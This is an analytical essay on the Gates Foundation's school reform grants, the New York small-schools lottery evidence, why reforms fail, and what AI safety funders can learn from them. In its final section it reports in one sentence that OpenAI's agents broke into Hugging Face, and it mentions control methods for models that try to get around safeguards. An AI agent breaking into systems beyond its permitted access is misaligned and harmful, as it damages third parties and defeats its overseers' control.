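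A central system assigns more than 90 percent of the city's new ninth graders. Each pupil ranks up to 12 schools. Small schools of choice give priority to pupils who live in the area and to those who have contacted the school, for example by visiting. When applicants with the same priority outnumber the places left, the system chooses among them at random.

In an example adapted from Bloom and Unterman, a school has 120 places and 360 applicants who did not get into a school they preferred. Eighty have the highest priority, and all get in. Another 100 have the next level of priority and compete for the remaining 40 places, so each has a 40 percent chance. The other 180 have no chance. Researchers study only the 100 whose admission depended on luck.

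Because some losers get into another small school further down their list, researchers scale up the gap in outcomes between winners and losers. If winners are 70 percentage points more likely than losers to attend a small school and 7 points more likely to graduate, the estimated effect of attending is 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 points.

### From ninth grade to the labour market

MDRC published its findings in stages as pupils grew older. *Study Finds Success in NYC's 'Small Schools'* (Viadero, 2010) reported the first results, from 105 schools and 21,000 pupils. *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates* (MDRC, 2012) added graduation rates for a second year's intake, and Bloom and Unterman (2014) estimated from 12,130 pupils that the schools raised the graduation rate by 9.5 percentage points. Education Week's *College & Workforce Readiness Report Roundup* (2014) and Chalkbeat's *New York City's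 experiment with small high schools helped students stay in college, study shows* cover the first findings on college, from 2014 and 2019. The latest figures are in MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) and FutureEd's *Small Schools' Long-Term Effects on Student Outcomes*.

The table gives the effect of attending a small school of choice, in percentage points.

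| Published | Graduated in four years | Other effects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | +6.8 (68.7 against 61.9 percent) | On track to graduate after ninth grade: +10 | Viadero |
| 2012 | +8.6 (67.9 against 59.3 percent) | Graduated within five years, first intake only: +7.1 | MDRC |
| 2014 | +9.4 | Enrolled in college: +8.4 | Education Week |
| 2019 | +9.5 | Enrolled in college: +7.4. In college four years after high school: +4.6. Degree by then: +2, not statistically significant | Chalkbeat |
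| 2026 | +8 (76 against 68 percent) | Enrolled straight after high school: +9.5. Four-year degree within six years: +2.5. Employment and earnings: no effect | MDRC; FutureEd |

In every release, the graduation gain was about 7 to 10 percentage points. For the first intake it was 6.8 points after four years and 7.1 after five, so the small schools were not just getting pupils through faster. Nearly all of the gain was in Regents diplomas, for which pupils must pass five state exams. Almost every group of pupils benefited, including those who arrived with low scores. More small-school pupils also reached the English score that exempts them from remedial classes at the City University of New York, but there was no such gain in mathematics. Studies disagree about whether the schools cost more per pupil, but MDRC found that they cost less per graduate because more pupils finished on time.

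These gains are much smaller than the one Gates cited in 2017, when he said small schools' graduation rates were more than 30 points higher than those of the schools they replaced. In the 2012 results, 68 percent of small-school pupils graduated, compared with an average of 40 percent at the closed schools. But 59 percent of the comparison group, who attended other city schools, also graduated, so only about a third of the 28-point difference came from attending a small school. The rest may reflect differences between pupils, the closing of the worst schools, or other reforms in the city at the time.

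The 2026 results cover 16,000 pupils who entered high school between 2005 and 2008, for up to six years after they were due to graduate. Fifty-three percent of small-school pupils went on to college, against 43 percent of the comparison group, and almost 15 percent earned a four-year degree, against 12 percent. About 10 percent of each group earned a two-year degree. The schools therefore sent about ten more pupils in every 100 to college, but only two or three more finished a four-year degree in that time. Chalkbeat had warned in 2019 that some of these pupils could end up with debt and no degree.

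Gains in college enrolment and degrees were larger for pupils who were already proficient in mathematics when they entered high school. *Improving High School Math Outcomes* (Shih, Unterman and Nash, 2026) found the same pattern for gains in mathematics. Better relationships with teachers probably could not make up for arithmetic that pupils had not learned in earlier years.

MDRC found no effect on employment or earnings but cautioned that it might be too early to see one, since many of the pupils were still studying. The last intake should have finished high school in 2012, so the six years of follow-up ended in 2018, when those pupils were about 24. They are now in their early thirties, and newer earnings records could show whether the extra diplomas and degrees raised their pay.

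### A second team checks the result

The Gates Foundation helps pay for MDRC's study, so confirmation from researchers with other funding is valuable. *Small High Schools and Student Achievement* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak, 2013) used the same admissions system and had support from the National Science Foundation. It covered 108 of 151 unselective small-school programmes, with a sample of 10,204 pupils according to Blueprints' *Small Schools of Choice*.

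Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues handled the lotteries more strictly than MDRC did. Whether a pupil enters the lottery at her third choice depends on what happened at her first two, so pupils in the same lottery may have had different chances of reaching it. MDRC used every choice on a pupil's list and argued that these unequal chances were probably not a serious problem. Abdulkadiroğlu's team kept only pupils who had listed a small school first, which gave them a smaller sample but a cleaner comparison.

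Their results were similar. Pupils at small schools got higher scores on all five main Regents exams, earned more credits and were more likely to graduate and go to college. They did no better on the SAT, a college admission test. The press release, quoted by Greene in Education Next's *More Research Showing Small Schools Work, Gates Remains Silent*, gives gains of 9 percent in graduation and 7 percent in college enrolment, though it is unclear whether these are percentages or percentage points. The gain in mathematics scores does not contradict MDRC's finding, because MDRC had counted pupils who scored above a high mark, and an average can rise without more pupils reaching that mark.

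The economists also tested whether one unusually good intermediary was responsible for the effects. Eighteen organisations had helped create the schools, and with a few exceptions the effects were similar across them, though the estimates were less precise because each organisation had fewer pupils. In the city's surveys, pupils at small schools reported fewer courses and activities but closer monitoring and more contact with teachers, roughly as the foundation had expected in 2000, when it blamed large schools for leaving teenagers anonymous.

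### New schools in one city

A funder elsewhere cannot assume that small schools will have these effects, because New York's were unusual in more than their size. Would-be founders competed for approval, and by 2008 the city was judging their proposals against ten criteria, such as high expectations and lasting relationships between teachers and pupils. Each school typically started with a new principal, new teachers and one ninth-grade class, then added a grade each year. It also received about $400,000 in start-up money and help from an intermediary. Joel Klein, who ran the city's schools then, told The Hechinger Report that other cities failed because they divided large schools without creating a new culture in each part.

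None of the lotteries involved a conversion school, so the results do not contradict the evaluators' disappointing findings about those schools. The results also concern a small part of the foundation's spending, since it put about $150 million into New York's small schools, or 7 to 8 percent of the $2 billion in Gates's letter. The foundation could have been right that the programme as a whole was disappointing and still have missed how well one part was working.

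Evidence from other schools is mixed. Bloom and Unterman describe a study by Amy Ellen Schwartz of New York University and two colleagues, who used the distance between pupils' homes and the nearest small school to estimate its effect. New York's small schools from the 1990s appeared to lower graduation rates, while those opened after 2002 raised them. Families choose where to live, so this method is weaker than a lottery. But if the result is right, size alone cannot explain the later success, and the good reports about the Annenberg Challenge's New York schools deserve more suspicion. eSchool News' *Smaller urban high schools found to boost achievement* (2010) reports on a study of 23 small high schools in Chicago, which found better graduation rates but no gain in college admission test scores. Evidence-Based Programs' *NYC Small Schools of Choice Evidence Summary* gives New York's schools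 only its second-highest rating, "Near Top Tier", because no one has repeated the experiment elsewhere.

Schwartz raised another doubt when the first results came out. Lottery winners had got into a school they wanted, while many losers went to one they had ranked lower, so some of the benefit might have come from getting their choice. Researchers could test this by comparing winners and losers of admission lotteries for popular large schools. If those winners also did much better, the case for small size would weaken.

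The schools that lottery losers attended may also have got worse. While the new schools were adding a grade a year, places were short and the remaining large schools became more crowded. Small schools also took fewer pupils who were still learning English, 6 percent compared with 12 percent in the comparison schools. Crowding and this difference in intake would both widen the gap between winners and losers, even without any improvement in the small schools. However, other research cited by Chalkbeat suggests that the city's other high schools improved as small schools spread, in which case the lottery results understate the reform's effect.

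### Did the foundation bury the findings?

Greene has been the foundation's harshest critic on this point. In *Gates the Bizarro Foundation* (2012), a post on his blog, he wrote that the foundation had paid for a rigorous study and then "couldn't wait" for the results. In an interview with Hartmann, who writes for The Giving Review, he said the foundation at first ignored MDRC's 2010 report, left it off its website, issued no press release and "buried it". Once the report became known, he said, the foundation claimed that small schools had succeeded because they invested in teacher quality.

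The Gates Foundation publicly praised the findings of MDRC's 2010 report, so saying it "buried" the report is too strong. Viadero's 2010 article, published the day after MDRC released the report, quotes a prepared statement in which the foundation called the findings "great news for New York City students". Phillips also praised them in eSchool News. The Carnegie Corporation, which had helped pay for the schools, welcomed the report the same day in *New Research Validates Reform Efforts in NYC High Schools* (2010). The Gates Foundation also went on funding MDRC's research, including the 2026 results. This evidence does not show whether the foundation put the 2010 report on its own website. Greene complained again in 2013, in Education Next, that he could find no comment from the foundation on the study by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues. Another funder supported that study, so silence about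 it is weaker evidence of an attempt to hide something than silence about a study the foundation had funded itself.

His complaint about reinterpretation has more support. In its 2010 statement, the foundation praised reforms that improve "the quality of the interaction between students and teachers", which made New York's success sound like an argument for the new strategy. Teachers may well have contributed to that success, since principals of the new schools had more say in hiring. But the lotteries cannot separate the effect of better teachers from that of small size, and letting a new school choose its staff is a very different policy from rating every teacher in a district.

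The foundation also said that the study would not change its priorities. Its spokesman, Chris Williams, said small schools should be able to sustain themselves once they were running. That had been the plan from the start, and most of New York's small schools are still open. Self-sufficiency is a good reason to stop funding existing schools, but it does not explain why the foundation would not help other cities open new ones.

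Gates gave a better reason in 2017, when he said that closing and replacing schools used up too much money and political support. New York's mayor controlled the schools, and the teachers' union had helped to plan the new ones. Even so, the union sued in 2010 to stop the city from closing 19 more schools, and a judge delayed the closures by at least a year. A city with a weaker mayor or a more hostile union might never have started replacing its schools.

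### From small schools to networks

The same year, the foundation announced the Networks for School Improvement. According to THE Journal's *Gates Foundation Needs to Avoid Past Blunders in Future Ed Investment*, the foundation expected to fund about 30 groups of schools, beginning in high-need areas of six to eight states. Each network would identify its own problems, try solutions and adjust them using data on pupils' learning, progress and success after high school. A team of specialists in coaching, data and "continuous improvement" would support each network. The networks were one of four areas that would share $1.7 billion.

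The plan resembles the Annenberg Challenge in Chicago, where schools formed networks and chose what to work on. Many of Chicago's outside partners were new to that work, and the foundation could avoid this weakness by giving each network experienced specialists. Kevin Welner, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, still warned the foundation against repeating habits from its earlier programmes, including unrealistic expectations, too much faith in data and too little help for local people to do the work. He wanted it to listen to parents, teachers and pupils, and to take poverty and racism more seriously as obstacles to learning.

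A spokesperson told Chalkbeat that the networks drew on the foundation's lesson that successful schools, "large or small", supported their teachers, knew their pupils and expected a lot of them. Bob Hughes, who directed the foundation's work with schools, had run New Visions, the intermediary behind many of New York's small schools. But those schools had these qualities from the day they opened, with staff who had chosen to work there, whereas networks have to develop them in existing schools, where the foundation's earlier grants did least well.

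Local choice also makes the networks hard to compare, as it did with the Annenberg Challenge's 18 sites. If one network works on ninth-grade attendance and another on college applications, a funder can see whether each met its own target, but not which approach helped pupils more unless all the networks also report a few of the same outcomes.

### Stopping before the evidence arrives

Gates wrote in 2009 that a foundation has no customer complaints, competitors or share price by which to judge its performance. It has to arrange its own feedback, and in education the most important results take years to appear. Pupils who entered New York's small schools in 2005 could not graduate until 2009, and MDRC did not report a clear effect on their four-year degrees until 2026. A funder who waited for the degree results before deciding whether to stop would have kept paying for 17 years longer than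 the foundation did.

The foundation would have had to wait only about two years for the graduation results, at a cost that depended on how much of the programme it kept. Two more years at the average rate of the previous nine would have cost roughly $440 million. New York's share was about $25 million a year, or $50 million for two years. The foundation could have stopped paying for conversions, which had the weakest results, and kept funding new schools until the lottery results arrived.

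Suppose an effective programme is worth $500 million to the funder, who would lose all of that by abandoning it for good. If the programme does not work, the funder wastes whatever it spends while it waits to find out. If *p* is the probability that the programme works, waiting at a cost of $50 million is worthwhile when 500*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 9 percent. At a cost of $440 million, *p* has to be above about 47 percent. A funder with serious doubts could therefore reasonably have refused to continue the whole programme and still have paid to find out whether it worked in New York.

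The foundation could also have looked at an earlier measure, whether pupils were on track to graduate at the end of ninth grade. The first intake in MDRC's study reached that point in June 2006, two years before the change of strategy. Across all the pupils in the 2010 report, 58.5 percent of those in small schools were on track, against 48.5 percent of the comparison group. With about 2,500 pupils on each side in one year's intake, the standard error of such a gap is about 1.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because pupils in the same school tend to have similar results. If the first intake's gap was close to 10 points, the foundation could have known by the end of 2006 that New York's small schools were helping pupils stay on track.

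Early measures can also be misleading. The teacher partnerships showed a promising interim trend in 2016, but it had faded a year later. In New York, a 9.5-point gain in college enrolment was followed by a gain of only 2.5 points in four-year degrees. Funders should use early measures to decide whether to extend funding briefly, and later ones to decide whether to expand.

Funders find it easier to decide when to stop if they write a **stop rule** in advance, stating what evidence, by what date, will end or continue a programme. For small schools, the foundation might have decided in 2004 to end conversions if pupils' work had not improved by the third year, and to keep funding new schools if lottery winners were at least 5 percentage points more likely to be on track after ninth grade. Such a rule makes it harder for a new director with other ideas to end a good programme, or for supporters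 of a failing one to keep getting it extended.

A stopping rule should also cover evidence that arrives after the funding ends. If a funder is willing to come back, stopping too early means a delay and the expense of rebuilding a team. The Gates Foundation's decision to stop in 2008 was defensible given what it knew. Its decision in June 2010 to leave its priorities unchanged is harder to defend, because by then it had much stronger evidence for New York's new schools than for the teacher ratings that had replaced them.

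## Working out why a programme failed

A funder's explanation of one failure shapes what it pays for next. After the results of the small schools programme, Gates concluded that the foundation should concentrate on teachers. Education Next's *Gates Foundation Follies (Part 1)* argues that the foundation also concluded that paying districts to divide their schools was not enough and that it needed political influence over them.

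After the teacher programme failed, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution observed that people usually give one of three reasons when a school reform disappoints: schools did not follow the model faithfully, the reform did not have enough time, or something changed along the way, such as state policy or funding. People who like an idea tend to give these reasons first, because none of them implies that the idea was wrong.

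### Five explanations and the evidence for each

**Theory failure** means that people carried out the plan and it did not produce the expected result. **Implementation failure** means that they did not carry out the plan as intended, so nobody tested the idea. A funder should usually drop an idea after a theory failure, but trying again may make sense after an implementation failure.

To tell whether a programme failed because its theory was wrong or because schools implemented it poorly, an evaluator needs a record of what each school did as well as its results. If the schools that followed the plan most closely did no better than the others, the theory is probably wrong. If they did much better, poor implementation is the more likely explanation, though well-run schools tend both to follow plans and to teach well for other reasons.

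A **changed context** means that events outside the programme stopped it from working. An evaluator would look for a site whose results fell after a particular event while results at other sites held steady. Difference-in-differences cancels out events that affect funded and comparison schools equally, such as a harder state test. So a statewide event can explain a poor estimate only if it hurt the funded schools more, for example by taking up time their staff needed for the reform.

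People who say a programme failed because it had too little time should be able to point to progress in the early steps of its plan. If principals already give teachers better feedback but pupils' scores have not moved, it makes sense to wait. If the feedback is as poor as it was in the first year, two more years are unlikely to help.

Finally, the **comparison group may have received the same reform**. The evaluator then has to find out what the comparison schools were doing and look for places without the reform.

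A reform that comparison schools also adopt can produce the same small estimate as one that funded schools implement poorly. Let *e* be the effect of the full plan, *f* the share of the plan that funded schools carry out, and *c* the share that comparison schools carry out without the grant. The expected difference in outcomes between the two groups is *e* × (*f* − *c*).

Suppose the full plan would raise scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and the evaluation has a standard error of 0.03. If funded schools carry out 90 percent of the plan and comparison schools none of it, the expected gap in scores is 0.09, or three standard errors, so a result near zero would be strong evidence against the theory. The expected gap falls to 0.02 if funded schools carry out only 20 percent of the plan, or if they carry out 90 percent and comparison schools carry out 70 percent. The evaluation would usually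 miss a gap that small, so a result near zero would be only weak evidence against the theory.

The formula assumes that half a plan has half the effect, but a plan whose parts depend on one another may have no effect until all of them are in place.

### What stopped the teacher programme

On its page for the final evaluation, RAND lists four possible reasons why the partnerships did not achieve dramatic improvement: incomplete implementation, outside influences such as new state policies, too little time, and "a flawed theory of action". Several of these, it adds, may have combined. In their later brief, Stecher and colleagues describe a conflict between using ratings to help teachers improve and using them to decide pay, tenure and dismissal, but they do not include a flawed theory among their explanations. They call these explanations speculation, because the evaluation did not show why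 the programme failed.

That conflict is a flaw in the theory. A principal who wants to help a teacher needs her to admit what she finds difficult. If she could lose a raise or her job because of the same conversation, she has a reason to hide her difficulties, and the principal has a reason to score her kindly. The foundation asked the sites to use the ratings for both purposes, so a site that did exactly as it was told would have run into the problem.

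The evidence for incomplete implementation is strong. Stecher and colleagues write that the sites did not fully carry out any of the main policies on staffing, training, or pay and careers. But Matthew Kraft of Brown University, a co-author of the study of state teacher evaluations, said in an interview quoted by Nonprofit Quarterly (2018) that a "messy rollout" could not account for the results, because the districts were well placed to carry out the reforms. He thought the reforms themselves had limited potential.

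Kraft and the evaluators can both be right. The foundation had screened the sites carefully and paid them well, but none of the seven created the career ladders it wanted, and none found a good way to match training to ratings. If a capable site had a 50 percent chance of failing at such a step through its own mistakes, the chance that all seven would fail independently would be 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent, so a shared cause is much more likely. One cause Stecher and colleagues suggest is that the sites had few successful models to copy. The theory of change included the claim that sites could turn ratings into better decisions, so when every site struggles to do that, the plan is at least partly at fault.

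The other explanations are weaker. Stecher and colleagues mention new tests in all four states, tighter education budgets in two, a merger, and changes of leadership in some districts. New tests and tighter state budgets would have affected comparison schools too. Pupils' results had little time to improve, but the early steps had not improved much after six years either.

New state rules may have hidden some of the programme's effect. But Bleiberg and colleagues found that such rules had no discernible effect on test scores, even five years after states adopted them. This also counts against the claim that the reforms only need more time.

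Their study does not settle whether strict ratings work, because the states stopped at much the same step as the partnerships. In a database of teacher contracts that Bleiberg and colleagues cite, 91 percent of large districts required feedback on teachers' evaluations, but 61 percent used evaluations as a criterion for dismissal and 42 percent offered bonuses for good ones. Nationally, fewer than 1 percent of teachers were rated unsatisfactory.

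Earlier simulations predicted that dismissing 10 to 20 percent of new teachers for low value-added scores would raise pupils' scores by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. Bleiberg and colleagues could rule out gains as large as 0.015 in mathematics and 0.009 in English. But states dismissed few teachers, so these estimates measure what such laws achieve in practice and provide little evidence about the effect of dismissals on the simulated scale.

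### The five explanations side by side

The table applies each explanation to the three programmes.

| Explanation | Annenberg Challenge in Chicago | Gates small schools grants | Intensive Partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory failure | Likely: grants too small and partners too inexperienced to change a school | Likely for conversions, where smaller units did not bring better teaching; the New York lotteries contradict it for start-ups | On RAND's list; likely for the step from ratings to decisions |
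| Implementation failure | Partial: networks formed, but ten failed | Partial: many conversions had barely begun to change lessons | On RAND's list; sites rated teachers but made limited use of the ratings |
| Changed context | Possible: the mayor took control before the first grants went out | Weak: a few districts got in the way | On RAND's list; weak, as many changes also affected comparison schools |
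| Too little time | Weak: researchers were still disappointed in 2004 | Open for conversions, because the evaluation ended early | On RAND's list; weak, as early steps had hardly improved |
| Same reform in comparison schools | Possible: other schools could buy similar help | Unlikely | A caveat in the brief by Stecher and colleagues; may hide a small gain |
| Best supported | Theory failure, with moderate confidence | Conversions: theory failure, tentatively | Theory failure at the step from ratings to decisions, with high confidence; later steps remain untested |

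Chicago's schools mostly followed the plan by forming networks, finding partners and applying for grants. But a partner could give each school only about a third of one person's time, and similar schools were buying outside help with their own money, so *f* and *c* were probably close. The programme was too weak to make its schools very different from others, so it is poor evidence about what a well-supported school could do if it chose its own method.

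Dividing large schools is harder to judge. Many people who believed in small schools blamed how funders and districts did it. A 2016 essay in Education Week called the reform "poorly shepherded" and noted that Meier had always described small size as necessary but not sufficient. A 2010 essay in the same publication pointed out that the successful networks, such as High Tech High and EdVisions, made each small school independent rather than a programme within a larger school.

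This supports implementation failure if the foundation planned for fully separate schools. But many converted schools had too few teachers and rooms to separate fully, and the foundation could have known that before it funded the conversions. So the plan was probably at fault, though three more years of data might have changed that conclusion.

### Greene's argument from local knowledge

Greene thinks these failures have one cause. In Education Next's *What Do Education Reform Failures Have in Common?* and in his interview with Hartmann, he makes an argument with three premises:

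1. Good teaching depends on the pupils, the teacher and the community. Greene compares it to parenting, where the same approach can suit one child and not another in the same family. Few practices help everywhere, and most people already know about those.
2. Planners do not have this knowledge. Greene likens foundations' five-year plans to Soviet central planning, in which no one had enough information to set everyone else's goals.
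3. The people who must carry out the plan gain nothing from it. The teacher programme interfered with teachers' autonomy without offering them tangible benefits, so they turned against it.

He concludes that top-down plans will fail both in the classroom and politically. He thinks a foundation should give families and communities the means to find their own solutions, or build new institutions that have to compete.

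New York's small schools are evidence against Greene's first premise. The city and its funders set a common size and common criteria. With few exceptions, every group of pupils benefited, whichever of the 18 intermediaries had helped create their school. A design that works for so many kinds of pupil can't depend entirely on local circumstances. But the designers did not tell teachers how to teach particular topics, such as fractions. Greene's premise is more plausible for teaching methods than for school size or who hires the staff.

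Jay P. Greene treats the New York results as support for his approach, and wrote on his blog that rigorous evidence had vindicated the small schools. Families chose the new schools and new staff ran them, which is close to what he recommends. He admires donors such as Rockefeller, who founded new universities on the German scientific model and let them compete with Harvard, instead of paying Harvard to build laboratories. New York's results support this advice, but they also show that a funder can design much of the institution that families then choose.

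The Annenberg record weakens the second premise. Chicago's local groups knew their city, but many of the partners they relied on had never worked with a school on long-term improvement. In New York, Meier and others had been creating small schools for years. Experience with this kind of work seems to have mattered more than being local. Greene could reply that Chicago gave power to organisations, not families. The Chicago results are therefore evidence against leaving the choice to local organisations, but they do not test leaving it to parents.

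The third premise has the best support. Bleiberg and colleagues found that the new state evaluations lowered teachers' job satisfaction, autonomy and sense of security, without higher pay to compensate. Washington and Dallas, where ratings came with much higher pay for the best teachers, did better. But Greene exaggerates when he says that districts quickly abandoned the partnerships' reforms once Gates stopped paying. Stecher and colleagues report that the sites kept systematic teacher evaluation and many of the new hiring policies, either because they valued them or state rules required them.

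Greene also says he predicted several failures, including the teacher programme and text messages that nudge students towards college. Two randomised trials of messages about applying for financial aid, which reached more than 800,000 students, found no effect on aid or enrolment. He had also warned that strict "no-excuses" charter schools might not produce long-term benefits. His record is less impressive than it looks, because he says himself that most reforms fail. If 80 percent do, someone who always predicts failure has about an even chance of being right three times in a row (0.8³ = 0.51).

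Critics with different remedies share his first premise. Schneider and Menefee-Libey (2018) argue in *Educational Reforms Still Have No Answer for School System* that successful schools adapt to local circumstances and that one-size-fits-all reform can't have a deep effect everywhere. But they count charter schools and vouchers among the reforms that have fallen short. They think reformers neglect poverty, which shapes what children learn, and promise voters more than schools can deliver. RAND's researchers similarly warned that better teaching alone might not be enough for dramatic gains. On this view, a plan can work as designed and still fail because the funder promised too much.

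### What happens when local people adapt the plan

Greene's own advice has had some influence on foundations. Megan Tompkins-Stange studied large education foundations in *Policy Patrons* (2016). Lyon, Bretas and Ready (2021) report in *Design Philanthropy* that several people at two of those foundations told her a 2005 chapter by Greene had inspired their interest in policy advocacy. He had argued that there was too little private money to change schools directly, and that it should go to activities with more leverage, such as research, advocacy, charter schools and small schools. Greene could fairly say that he had not recommended the national standards and uniform ratings that some funders went on to support.

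Tompkins-Stange compares foundations by whom they choose as partners, how closely they manage grantees, how they frame problems and how they judge results. Outcomes-oriented foundations (her examples are Gates and Broad) tend to choose expert organisations, keep control, look for technical solutions and want numerical evidence. Field-oriented ones, such as Ford and Kellogg, work more with community groups, delegate more, treat problems as complicated and accept other kinds of evidence.

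Lyon and colleagues studied a foundation that wrote a detailed vision of teaching but let outside organisations and schools decide how to carry it out. In that vision, technology would help fit high-quality materials to each pupil. The researchers held 73 interviews and surveyed teachers and administrators in 14 schools.

The foundation's vision weakened at each step. One organisation used the grant to continue its existing curriculum work and did not train teachers to use technology in the first year. One principal spent grant money on extra planning time, which was useful but only loosely related to the foundation's aims. A bilingual teacher set aside most of the materials because they were not in Spanish or were too hard, and found others online. Each decision made sense locally, and many teachers were pleased with the results.

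A funder who delegates in this way will find it hard to explain a disappointing result. If scores do not rise, the theory might be wrong, or the schools might never have tried it. RAND advises funders to measure how fully people carry out each part of a reform. This is even more important when every school is free to change the reform. A funder who wants to help other schools needs to know what the successful ones did. Greene might say that the funder should care only whether pupils learn more, but that is enough only for judging one school.

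### Why funders hear so little criticism

A funder could avoid some failures if people told it early that its plan would not work. Frederick Hess, who directs education policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, explains in his Education Next article *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism* why they rarely do.

As a young researcher at the University of Virginia, Hess studied how school systems in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Edgewood, Texas, responded to vouchers. A foundation that favoured school choice paid his costs, and its staff hoped he would find that competition improved schools. After two years and hundreds of interviews, he concluded that reality was much more complicated than that. The staff never threatened him or told him what to write, but they were disappointed, and he never heard from the foundation again.

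Hess argues that people learn which opinions attract money and soften the others, producing what he calls "an amiable conspiracy of silence". He doesn't accuse anyone of corruption. Foundation staff spend most of their time with people who have grants or want them, so they hear mostly agreement. They know this and joke about it, but they still hear little criticism. Critics who don't want money tend to be hostile, so staff stop listening, and the critics become angrier.

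One researcher's experience can't show how common this is, and a foundation may drop a grantee for other reasons. Interviews by Lyon and colleagues offer some independent support. The organisations they studied were unsure whether they could raise test scores, especially quickly, but all agreed to send the foundation test-score evidence twice a year. One credited its own work for higher scores, although its staff told the researchers it was hard to say what had caused the increase.

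A funder's choice of partners can make the problem worse. Sarah Reckhow, whose research Lyon and colleagues summarise, found that large foundations increasingly gave money to organisations that challenge the established school system. These organisations may be more willing to try something new, but they are less likely to include the principals and teachers who would have to carry out a plan in ordinary schools.

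Taking a foundation's money does not always stop people from criticising it, however. RAND and the American Institutes for Research told the Gates Foundation, which was paying them, that its programme had failed. Greene has taken Gates money and is one of the foundation's harshest critics. Schneider and Menefee-Libey first published their criticism in The Conversation, which also receives money from the foundation. But all of this criticism came after the foundation had spent most of the money for the programme in question. Hess's argument is more convincing about the planning stage, when the people best placed to find a flaw are often hoping for a grant.

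Hess and Greene disagree about what happens to foundation staff who make mistakes. Hess says it is hard to tell whether anyone is held accountable. Greene told Hartmann that at some foundations a whole team loses their jobs over a wrong bet. Staff have little reason to look for mistakes if they face no consequences, and good reason to hide them if they expect to be fired.

### The defence of taking risks

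Defenders of foundations argue that some failure is part of a foundation's job, and that a foundation with no failures is being too cautious. Officials who waste public money on an experiment may lose an election, so governments tend to be cautious. A foundation has no voters, so it can pay for ideas that will probably fail, in the hope that one success will be worth more than all the losses.

Caroline Fiennes, who writes about evidence in philanthropy, defends the Gates Foundation because it paid for a proper evaluation and published the embarrassing result. She compares it with Ark, a British charity that co-funded a programme in 25,000 schools in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. An evaluation found no effect on pupils' learning or teachers' absence after 18 months. Fiennes writes that "this is science" and that it is better to find out after six years than after 20 that a programme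 is not working.

Fiennes is right that funders should not be punished for publishing bad news. If they were, fewer would pay for evaluations, and the public would know less about failed programmes. The Gates Foundation's evaluations have made its programmes among the most useful failures in education philanthropy. Schneider and Menefee-Libey worry that funders who treat each failure as a bad bet will fund another programme without questioning their approach. The foundation did change its methods, but until 2017 it kept looking for one design that would work in many places.

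The argument about risk has weaknesses when applied to the partnerships. Taxpayers paid more of the programme's cost than the foundation did, and teachers and pupils had to live with a reform that did not work. Nonprofit Quarterly praised the foundation for evaluating and changing direction, but noted that its leaders answer to almost no one outside it.

Second, governments took the same risk at the same time. The Obama administration's Race to the Top programme offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants and favoured those that used pupils' results to judge teachers. The states that adopted new evaluations had all done so by 2017, so RAND's final report on the partnerships, published in June 2018, came too late to inform their decisions.

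## Which lessons apply to research funding

Defenders of the Gates Foundation compared its failed school programmes to experiments. AI safety research funders pay for actual experiments, as well as courses, policy groups and new organisations. A lesson from the schools applies to these funders only if the conditions that made it true there also exist in their field.

In 2018 Vox journalist Dylan Matthews judged school philanthropy by the standards of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that also works on AI safety. According to Nonprofit Quarterly (2018), Open Philanthropy asks how many people a problem affects and how deeply, how little attention other donors give it, and whether a funder has a clear way to make progress. Matthews concluded that American education is important but neither neglected nor tractable, because governments spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and interest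 groups block one another. Nonprofit Quarterly objected that he had ignored how the donors behaved, especially their habit of imposing their own solutions.

Matthews's questions help a donor choose a problem but not decide how to fund work on it. The answers in the table below are inferences from what is known about the two fields, not findings from a study comparing them.

| Lesson from the schools | Why it held there | Does it hold for AI safety research? |
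|---|---|---|
| People who must adopt a plan can refuse it | Districts employed the teachers and made the decisions | Partly: researchers volunteer, but companies and governments can ignore their results |
| A funder who pays a minority of the cost meets resistance | Gates paid 40 percent of the partnerships' cost | No: a few donors pay for most of the work, so conformity is the greater risk |
| Outcome measures expose failure | States tested pupils and counted graduates | No: the field has no agreed outcome |
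| Comparison groups show what a grant added | There were thousands of schools, and some held lotteries | Seldom: possible for people and small projects, not for the field |
| A null result has victims | Pupils go through school once | Less often, if researchers publish the result |
| Strong evidence comes late | Pupils take years to grow up | Yes, and AI systems change in the meantime |

### Who can refuse

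The teacher programme depended on principals and teachers who had not asked for it and whose districts paid them whether or not they did what the foundation wanted. Researchers, by contrast, choose whether to answer a request for proposals, and those who think the topic is pointless do not apply. Funders of AI safety research should therefore meet much less resistance from the people they pay.

The resistance is more likely to come later, because a finding makes AI safer only if AI companies or the governments that regulate them act on it, and they did not apply for the grant. Forbes India's *Change agents* describes how Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the field's largest funder, try to influence companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through research, policy advocacy and lobbying. In 2017 they tried a more direct approach, giving $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. In May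 2026, one of the funder's staff published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter wrote that the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

Companies and governments do use some of the research. Coefficient Giving, the organisation Tuna and Moskovitz fund, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gives examples from its own grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Evaluators check new models before release with Cybench, a test of hacking skills that Coefficient Giving supported at Stanford. Another grantee, Redwood Research, pioneered methods for keeping safeguards effective even when a model tries to get around them, and the UK AI Security Institute works on these methods. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's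 own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

A company can accept a test or an investigation without agreeing to act on the result. The partnership sites accepted the foundation's rating systems but made little use of the ratings, because acting on them would have meant conflict with teachers. For an AI company, the difficult step is likely to be delay. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Critics call this motivated reasoning. A funder who supports only such measures will probably see more of them adopted, but will learn nothing about how to get companies to accept measures that do slow them down.

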